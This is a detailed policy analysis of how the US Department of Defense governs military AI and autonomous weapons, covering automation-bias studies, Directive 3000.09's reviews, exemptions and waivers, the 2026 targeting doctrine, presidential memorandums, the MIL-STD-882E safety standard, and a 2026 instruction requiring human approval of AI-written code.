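Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its quality justifies. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports tests of both in a military setting. Horowitz is the official whose Pentagon office handled the directive's 2023 revision.

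The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

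Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. Participants with the least familiarity with AI had a 19% probability of changing their answer after AI advice. The probability peaked at 29% for those with moderate familiarity, then dropped to 22% for the most familiar. An index that combined familiarity, knowledge and experience showed a similar pattern, rising from 20% to 25% and then falling to 16%. Describing the AI as extensively tested had a smaller effect, raising the rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got none right.

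These rates measure reliance, which is not always an error, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is correct. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake. Still, the study suggests that a little exposure to AI can make people rely on it more, which is a problem for any training programme that offers only an introduction.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets training to be US Army officers at West Point. Their 2026 study compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's answer against a guide.

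| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most informative for a weapon operator, because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public made almost no distinction.

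The second row probably overstates algorithm aversion. The study counts anyone who does not switch as rejecting correct advice, and its 516 cadet trials are close to the total of about 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice was included (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). If those rounds were all included, the figure covers many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

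The results are encouraging but do not prove that training works. Cadets differ from other young adults in many ways, they took the test three years later, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that if an army's procedures place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's bias, a limit that recalls Patriot. More accurate machines may not solve the problem either. Earlier research they cite found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

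### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon now expects AI to initiate more actions. In April it revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

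The same document warns the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for attacks in their area whatever tools they use.

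A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Joint Staff said the revision came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future conditions. The official's statement can be consistent with the chapter, because the official was describing current technology and the chapter describes possible future systems. But the official did not say that people would stay in the loop if the department adopted those systems.

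Speed is the main practical difficulty. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, the Maven Smart System gave senior commanders information for decisions within minutes, rather than the hours or days it once took. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the concern in its title at a hearing in Washington in September. A person monitoring AI-initiated attacks at that pace could, like the Patriot crews, be able to intervene in principle but have little time or reason to do so.

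The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not forbid AI from initiating attacks while a human monitors it. If the AI and the weapon together select and engage targets while a person watches and can stop them, they form an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the 2023 directive permits. The directive also permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises, although most of these need senior approval. If the AI only proposes targets or assigns drones to look for them, the directive might not apply to it.

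The 2023 text would still rule out a supervised weapon with a display its trained operators could not understand, or one that attacked too fast for them to stop it before it caused unacceptable damage. It would also rule out a weapon that tended to keep attacking after the period its commander intended. These are useful limits on how AI could initiate an attack, but they do not reserve the decision to attack for a person. In the statement to Bloomberg, the official went further than the directive and promised a human in the loop, at least for decisions the department considers critical. The department could abandon that promise without violating the 2023 text.

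## How a weapon is reviewed, tested, approved or waived

Under the 2023 text, a few senior officials decide whether certain weapons allow enough human judgment. They conduct a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called the process "incredibly rigorous" and explained that anyone who proposes an autonomous weapon must either go through the review or qualify for an exemption.

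Suppose again that the Army wants a munition to search a valley for enemy radar vehicles. This one finds them with an image-recognition model, and nobody supervises it after launch. That makes it an autonomous weapon, so the Army must work out whether it needs the review.

### Which weapons are exempt

Under the flow chart in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a weapon can skip the review if an earlier approval covers it or if it belongs to one of four exempt categories. The directive does not explain the exemptions, but the likely reasons are fairly clear.

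1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode that is meant to be autonomous. An operator chooses what they attack, so a person keeps the decision that the review is mainly about.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or crewed platform against attacks too sudden or too large for people to handle. They may target only materiel, meaning equipment and not people, and an operator can stop them. They are also familiar. Deputy Secretary Hicks, quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), noted that the department had used systems such as Aegis and Phalanx for decades.
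3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations. They too may target only materiel, and the drafters presumably saw them as an extension of the defences on crewed ships.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. If a jammer picks the wrong radar, the harm usually ends when someone switches the jammer off.

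The radar hunter fits none of these categories. A radio link that let an operator call off each attack would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review because it searches for targets instead of defending something.

Defense is hardest to distinguish from attack when the weapon protects an uncrewed vehicle. The exemption from senior review for bases and crewed platforms covers only "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carried supplies and had an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near a tank formation, it could fight, and enemy tanks usually have people inside even though they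 count as materiel. A supply robot could therefore carry a gun that picks its own targets, and the gun would not need senior review as long as an operator could stop it in time.

Breaking Defense also reads the exemption for networked defences as allowing a weapon to keep firing after it loses contact with a distant operator. That reading is doubtful, because a weapon that nobody can contact arguably no longer counts as operator-supervised.

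The military service that wants a weapon initially decides whether it is exempt. Under the directive, department guidance must require the service to document an exemption, and the service "should" do so before development and again before fielding. But the directive doesn't require anyone to send that document to the officials who conduct the review, so they might never hear of a weapon that a service misclassified. Separately, commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

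### The two approvals

The Army would send its request for the radar hunter to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. That official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the research official. If the review does not end in approval, the flow chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The officials have no deadline for deciding.

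The first review is required before formal development, which starts with a decision called "Milestone B" in a major programme and after a preliminary design review in smaller ones. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. The Army could therefore build and fly early versions of the radar hunter before asking for approval. It could not send a prototype to war without approval, because any operational use counts as fielding under the directive.

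The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This suggests that a finished munition bought from a company might need only the second.

The officials must verify different things each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The weapon's capabilities, controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
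| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the commander's intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or seek input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections and a monitoring regime are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance under those conditions, including enemy action |
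| Correcting faults | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Operators | No separate check beyond human judgment | Training is adequate and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

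The first review mostly examines designs and plans, and the second mostly examines results. Before development, the officials would want to know how the radar hunter tells a military radar from a television van with a dish on its roof. The separate check on risks to non-targets is an improvement on the 2012 text, which had none.

Oddly, though, the list for the second review, before fielding, does not require officials to repeat the check. A recognition model that looks safe on paper may still make mistakes over real terrain, and by the second review test results would show how often. The general testing rules would probably reveal such mistakes anyway.

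The working group that the 2023 revision created helps the officials at both stages. Its members come from the reviewing officials' staffs, the Joint Staff, and the department's legal, AI and operational testing offices. Only federal employees and serving military personnel can be members. Horowitz described the group to DefenseScoop as "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their weapon needs a review. It gives that advice only if a service or agency asks.

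Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 text it "wasn't necessarily clear" how to start a review or whom to approach. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would make it easier for programme managers to go ahead. Both could be right, though a review process that people do not know how to start does not provide much scrutiny either.

### Testing a weapon that keeps changing

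The testing duties in Section 3 of the directive apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a weapon exempt from senior review must still be tested. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that they suit their purpose. Testers must then try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected emergent behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data.

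Later changes to the software bring further tests. The directive describes a weapon's behaviour through its "operating states" and a "state transition matrix", which shows how the weapon can move from one state to another. The radar hunter might have four states: searching, tracking, attacking and breaking off. If an update added a fifth, in which the weapon waited for a second munition to arrive, testers would have to identify the new state. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing across the department, could then order tests of that state or of the whole weapon.

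This method works better for software with distinct modes than for a model that engineers keep retraining. If the enemy repainted its radar vehicles, for example, the Army might retrain the recognition model on new pictures. The munition would still have the same four states and routes between them, but it might now move from searching to attacking when it detects a fuel truck. A test that checked only for new states would miss this. Testers must also check that an update has not degraded "critical safety features". That check would catch the problem if they counted target recognition as one of those features, but the directive does not say whether they should.

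An update also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of that approval. The directive does not define "substantially" or specify who decides. Whether an update needs review would therefore depend largely on how the officials worded the first approval. If they approved one version of the radar hunter's model, every retraining might need another review. If they approved any version that passed a fixed set of recognition tests, the Army could update the munition weekly. The broader approval seems more workable, but it would make the tests the main safeguard, and someone would have to run them properly for each update.

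The Department of Defense's 2023 text leaves more testing to the test director's discretion than its 2012 text did. The 2012 text required tests after "any further changes" and tests of every new or revised operating state, and left only whole-system tests to the director's discretion. In the 2023 text, the phrase "as directed by" the director also applies to tests of new operating states, and appears to apply to retesting after updates in general.

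A newer instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, treats code written with AI as unverified and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That would help if an AI tool rewrote the radar hunter's steering software. Retraining the recognition model on new pictures is the more important update, but the rule may not cover it because retraining might not change any code.

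### The waiver

Any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text joined its three reviewers with "and", so they may have had to ask together.

The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the testing duties, the requirement that the design allow human judgment, or the services' separate duty to have lawyers review every weapon. If the Deputy Secretary waived the reviews for the radar hunter, the Army would still have to do that work, but the senior officials would not have to verify it. The 2012 version explicitly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exception, so a waiver can remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete, though the services must still carry one out.

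Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a significant loophole. Some emergency procedure is reasonable, because soldiers under attack may need a weapon sooner than three senior officials can examine it. The bigger weakness is that the directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to review the weapon once the emergency is over, so a waiver granted for one war could in principle keep a weapon in service for decades. The White House's rules for civilian AI are stricter on this point, since agencies must recertify their waivers every year. The directive also does not define urgent need or require the department to publish the waiver, although Congress has separately demanded some reports.

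### What the public knows about the reviews

The senior review apparently had no cases in the directive's first decade. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo" it. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete process. So nobody had fully tried the review when CSIS called it rigorous.

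Breaking Defense suggested two explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received waivers. The services may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions, in which case the directive would have restrained them without any reviews taking place. The public record does not show whether they did.

Officials became less open after the 2023 revision. That August, Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which left open whether some of them were autonomous weapons. The same month, an unnamed senior defence expert told DefenseScoop that the department had "started that process" but that the details were "not unclassified". A spokesperson later said the department could not comment on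 the review of any particular weapon. In November, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive.

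The department does not appear to have published how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, refused or waived since 2023, and it gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for withholding the figures. There may be good reasons to keep individual cases secret. For example, if an enemy knew that the radar hunter had been approved as an unsupervised weapon, it would know that jamming the radio link might not stop an attack. Yearly totals would reveal much less, and the department did give a total in 2019, when it was zero.

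### Pressure to approve weapons faster

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has argued that the department's procedures are too slow for modern war. In July 2025, he wrote that adversaries had "a head start" in small drones and praised risk-taking as a way to overtake them (Defence Industry Europe, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launches directive to establish U.S. drone superiority*). The next month, he set up a counter-drone task force and said he wanted "speed over process", according to The War Zone. He also said that war was changing faster than "the process to support it", according to a Reuters report on his plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to the same report.

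Slow approval can also leave forces undefended. The Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important US bases exposed to drones, according to an article from Air University.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, made the opposite case in June 2026, after the President ordered a quick rewrite of the directive. In a letter that DefenseScoop obtained, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could also cause such an accident by manipulating a system fielded too hastily. If he is right, the harm to the military from skipping a review could far outweigh the time saved.

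Hegseth has also reduced the department's capacity to test. In May 2025 he ordered the operational test office to cut its staff by roughly half, saying some of its work was redundant. That may be true, but under the 2023 text the office's director orders retests, sets standards for data collection and approves test plans for major programmes. Frequent software updates would increase that work.

Officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, but some project teams may not be ready to provide one. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would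 continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February. The sample was small and included early projects and tools that were not weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who tests weapons. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the team preparing for the command will try out a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, so the people who run those tests might answer to the same commander who wants the weapons.

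The clearest example of the pressure is a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the use of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the department released it on 2 October and that it tells officials to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks. The department's press release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the main rules:

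- An official who refuses a request must document the reasons and send them to the counter-drone task force.
- If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the Secretary's office.
- Officials should grant interim or conditional approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
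- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a refusal must include a signed explanation, and that officials must use test results and approvals from other parts of the government to speed up their own decisions. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a corrected version of the memo dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who is unsure about a weapon therefore has a reason to approve it, because refusing means more paperwork and a record of having created a risk.

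The press release does not mention Directive 3000.09. It says the memorandum does not change existing policies on the operational use of counter-drone systems or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Many of these systems would not need the senior review anyway. A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base is usually exempt, and so is an autonomous jammer that harms only equipment. For those weapons, the main checks left are testing and the safety and legal reviews, and the memorandum speeds up both reviews.

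Ten days may be enough for lawyers to review a jammer that closely resembles one they have already approved. A gun that picks its own targets with a newly retrained model would be harder to review, because the lawyers would need to know how often the model mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. The 10 days begin only when the lawyers have the necessary information, so they could insist on seeing test results for that error before the period starts.

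## Department-wide rules for military AI that is not a weapon

Most military AI will never go through the review for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed vehicles and anything else that is not a weapon system. Other rules still apply to that AI. The Pentagon has ethical principles for all its AI, and two presidents have issued memorandums on AI in national security. Engineers also use a safety standard that covers equipment and infrastructure as well as weapons, and a new instruction on software took effect in September 2026.

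These rules mostly require tests, records or a way to intervene when something goes wrong. Some require a person to make a decision, but usually about whether a machine is safe enough to use rather than what it should do next. The clearest requirement for human approval applies to changes in computer code.

### The five ethical principles

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the department's AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, for combat and non-combat uses alike. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 repeats them for weapons. In outline, they are:

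- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
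- **Governable:** the department designs AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Only the first principle concerns human judgment, and it does not define what people have to judge. An officer who carefully decided to let a program run a warehouse alone could satisfy it. The last principle calls for an off switch without specifying who must be able to use it, so an automatic cut-out might be enough. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) is stricter on this point, because it would have human operators keep "a means for human intervention" to shut down a misbehaving system.

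In June 2022 Deputy Secretary Hicks signed a plan for applying the principles, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It covers six areas: governance, trust among the people who use AI in war, the life cycle of AI products, checking requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. It is a management plan and does not list decisions that people must make themselves. If the department wanted such a list, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would be the natural person to write it, because a charter from the Department of Defense (2024) makes that official the Secretary's principal adviser on adopting AI.

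Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed. The hardware supplier Sealevel's *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI Toward Speed* describes two of the strategy's projects that reach well beyond weapons. One gives all personnel access to commercial AI models, and the other is to produce a playbook for rapidly building and deploying AI agents that would "transform enterprise workflows". The strategy uses the term "responsible AI" differently from the five principles, mainly to demand models without ideological tuning or suppliers' limits on lawful military use.

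The strategy does not appear to have formally cancelled the principles. The 2023 directive still quotes them, and the *EDD RAI Compliance Brief* (2026), an unofficial document dated the same month as the strategy, checks a training programme against each one. The brief is weak evidence of department policy, but it suggests that people inside the system still treated the principles as current.

The software instruction of September 2026 requires the department's organisations to set and monitor performance benchmarks for AI, minimise unintended bias, and keep records of the models and significant datasets used to generate or test software. These duties closely match three of the principles (reliable, equitable and traceable), but the instruction's reference list includes neither the 2020 memorandum nor the 2022 Pathway. Parts of the principles therefore now appear in a newer rule that does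 not depend on the original memorandum. The instruction also calls for ways to roll back faulty software but has no general requirement for an off switch.

According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, Congress has also ordered a cross-functional team, in section 1533 of the yearly defence policy law, to create a standard framework for assessing, governing and approving the development, testing and deployment of AI models. An official might therefore have to approve a model before a depot could use it, but that would not necessarily give anyone at the depot a say in the model's later decisions.

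### The presidential memorandums of 2024 and 2026

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, covered AI across the national security agencies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the text under the title *National Security Memorandum on AI*. A framework published with the memorandum set rules for "high-impact" uses, broadly those in which an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously harm national security, people's rights or their safety.

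Before using AI for a high-impact purpose, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system under realistic conditions. It also had to train operators, provide appropriate human oversight, and monitor the system once it was in use. This oversight did not have to include a person approving each action, and officials could waive some of the safeguards. The framework prohibited some uses outright, including removing people from the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

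The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 kept NSM-25's language on human accountability but dropped its requirements for several layers of review before deployment. Of the new memorandum's four headings, adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, the last two contain most of its safeguards.

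The assurance clause requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A warehouse program could meet that definition if its managers reviewed a weekly report and fixed any mistakes, even if nobody could stop the program while it was making them. The definition does not mention a human operator, so in principle a second program could do the monitoring.

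The same clause also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. This protects a unit from losing a tool during an operation. It also means that if a supplier noticed its model failing at many bases at once, it would have to persuade the government to turn the model off.

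The accountability clause is mainly about rights, so it is narrower than its name suggests. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, requires respect for civil liberties and privacy, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for "these obligations". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum more broadly, as preserving clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. A commander whose driverless truck hit someone would presumably still answer for it under other military rules.

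Commentators disagree about how much protection the change removed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. EPIC has the stronger argument on human oversight, since an agency can satisfy the controllability clause without putting a person in charge. But the 2024 framework's main examples of high-impact use involved areas such as surveillance, intelligence and dangerous materials, so its repeal probably mattered less for a machine that moves crates.

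The replacement could even be stronger for such machines. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026. The policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, the White House's civilian memorandum, but only "to the extent appropriate", so the drafters could leave out that memorandum's provisions on human oversight and fail-safes for robots and vehicles. If they kept the provisions, they would extend them to AI on classified military networks.

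The repeal also left a gap, because it took effect immediately and the new policy was not due for three months. Agencies' own policies presumably continued in the meantime. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four headings to become contract requirements. If they do, a supplier might learn from its contract what "controllable" means in practice.

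### How the safety standard treats autonomy

The Department of Defense's Military Standard 882E, *System Safety* (2012), is less well known than the ethical principles but much more specific. It covers hazards in systems, equipment and infrastructure, from design through production and use to disposal, so it could apply to a factory robot or a power plant as well as a missile. It sets the minimum acceptable safety effort for any department system, although it normally binds a contractor only if the contract requires it.

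For hardware, engineers estimate how severe a mishap would be and how likely it is. Likelihood is hard to estimate for software because engineers cannot reliably predict from past data how often a particular function will fail. The standard instead uses the amount of control the software has.

Mishap severity has four categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps include injuries that make someone miss a day or more of work, and negligible ones are less severe.

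Engineers then find the row that matches the software's degree of control. The number in each cell is the "software criticality index", and software with an index of 1 requires the most work.

| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it controls hardware, with no assured way to detect a problem and step in before a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
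| 2. Semi-autonomous: it controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or it shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: it issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: it informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
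| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the project must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 the project need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the code or the design. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. At index 5 no safety work is needed once safety engineers have confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

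A driverless forklift, for example, might have software that steers and brakes, and a bumper that works independently of the software and cuts the power in time if it senses a person. The forklift could kill a worker, so the severity is catastrophic. Because of the bumper, the software falls in row 2, which gives an index of 1 in the first column. The engineers must therefore analyse everything down to the code and test the safety functions in depth.

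Removing the bumper would move the software up to row 1, but the index would stay at 1 because the table has no higher level. If the designers instead kept the bumper, added other independent safeguards, and required a worker to confirm each movement, the software could move to row 3, with an index of 2, and the engineers would no longer have to analyse its code. Human approval can therefore reduce the safety work, but the standard does not require approval, and a manufacturer can do the extra analysis instead of employing the worker. The approval might not have to come from a person, because the standard does not define "control entity".

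The manufacturer may also be able to skip some of the analysis. If the index 1 work is missing or incomplete, the project must record a high risk and report it to the program manager, a government official. The manager either pays for the work or prepares a formal assessment so that the appropriate authority can accept the risk. A representative of the forklift's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

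This duty requires a person to decide, before workers are exposed to the danger, whether to accept the risk of a particular version of the forklift. Nobody has to approve the forklift's movements afterwards.

The standard also ranks safeguards that depend on people low. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then change the design to reduce it, then add protective features such as the bumper, and then provide warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and designers should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be critical or catastrophic. The Patriot shootdowns show why engineers might distrust a safeguard that depends mainly on an operator's attention. A law requiring a worker to watch the forklift would add one of the weaker protections in the standard's ranking, at least against accidents.

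The standard is meant only to prevent accidents. A program that decided which units received fuel first, but didn't control any pumps or give anyone safety information, could fall into row 5 and need no further safety work, even if an officer used to make that decision. The standard therefore offers little help to people who want a civilian mandate in order to keep human influence over important activities.

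AI also fits the method poorly. Much of what a trained model does depends on numerical values learned from data, which engineers cannot check line by line as they would ordinary code. A forklift with an AI vision system might pass a thorough code analysis and still fail to recognise a worker in an unusual uniform, so testing would have to catch that failure. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives project teams more detailed guidance on the required tasks, but it is now eight years old.

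DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon safety officials, reported in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The department was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. A new edition, 882F, would follow only if the responsible bodies chose revision.

No such edition appears to have replaced 882E. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists 882E with Change 1, dated September 2023, as the current version. DeLuca and Vega link that change to the department's plan to reduce civilian harm. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety publication in May 2026.

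### Human approval of code written by AI

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), Instruction 8430.01, which took effect on 8 September, contains the clearest requirement for human approval outside weapons. Each part of the department must set up a review process scaled to risk, in which a person always checks and approves any change an AI tool makes to functions critical to security or safety. If an AI tool rewrites a forklift's braking code, for example, a person must approve the change before it goes ahead.

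The instruction applies to every organisation in the department and to programs of any cost. It covers software embedded in equipment, commercial software, office systems and national security systems. The main exception is software funded as research, technology development or prototyping, but the instruction covers that too once the department starts to buy it or use it in operations. An experimental forklift could therefore run on AI-written code that nobody had approved under this rule, but the depot could not put it into regular service without that approval.

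The approval duty itself is narrower. It does not apply in several similar situations:

- An AI tool changes the layout of the forklift's maintenance menu. The change still needs a code review, but the rule does not specifically require human approval unless the menu affects safety or security.
- A programmer rewrites the braking code without AI. Ordinary reviews and tests apply.
- The forklift's own AI decides when to brake. The rule concerns changes to software, and this is the software doing its job.

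Retraining the forklift's vision model on new pictures of workers could also change when the forklift brakes. The approval rule may not cover retraining because, as with a weapon's recognition model, the code might stay the same. A separate part of the instruction requires the responsible organisation to check any AI capability's performance against measurable benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring it in use. A retrained model would therefore probably be tested, but a person would not necessarily have to approve it.

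The instruction's glossary does not define "safety-critical". Standard 882E has a usable definition, anything whose failure could have critical or catastrophic consequences, but the instruction does not cite it. An organisation could choose a narrower meaning and send fewer changes to a person for approval. It would also have to choose the reviewer. The rule on human approval does not require the reviewer to be independent of the project, so the programmer who asked the AI for the code might also approve it.

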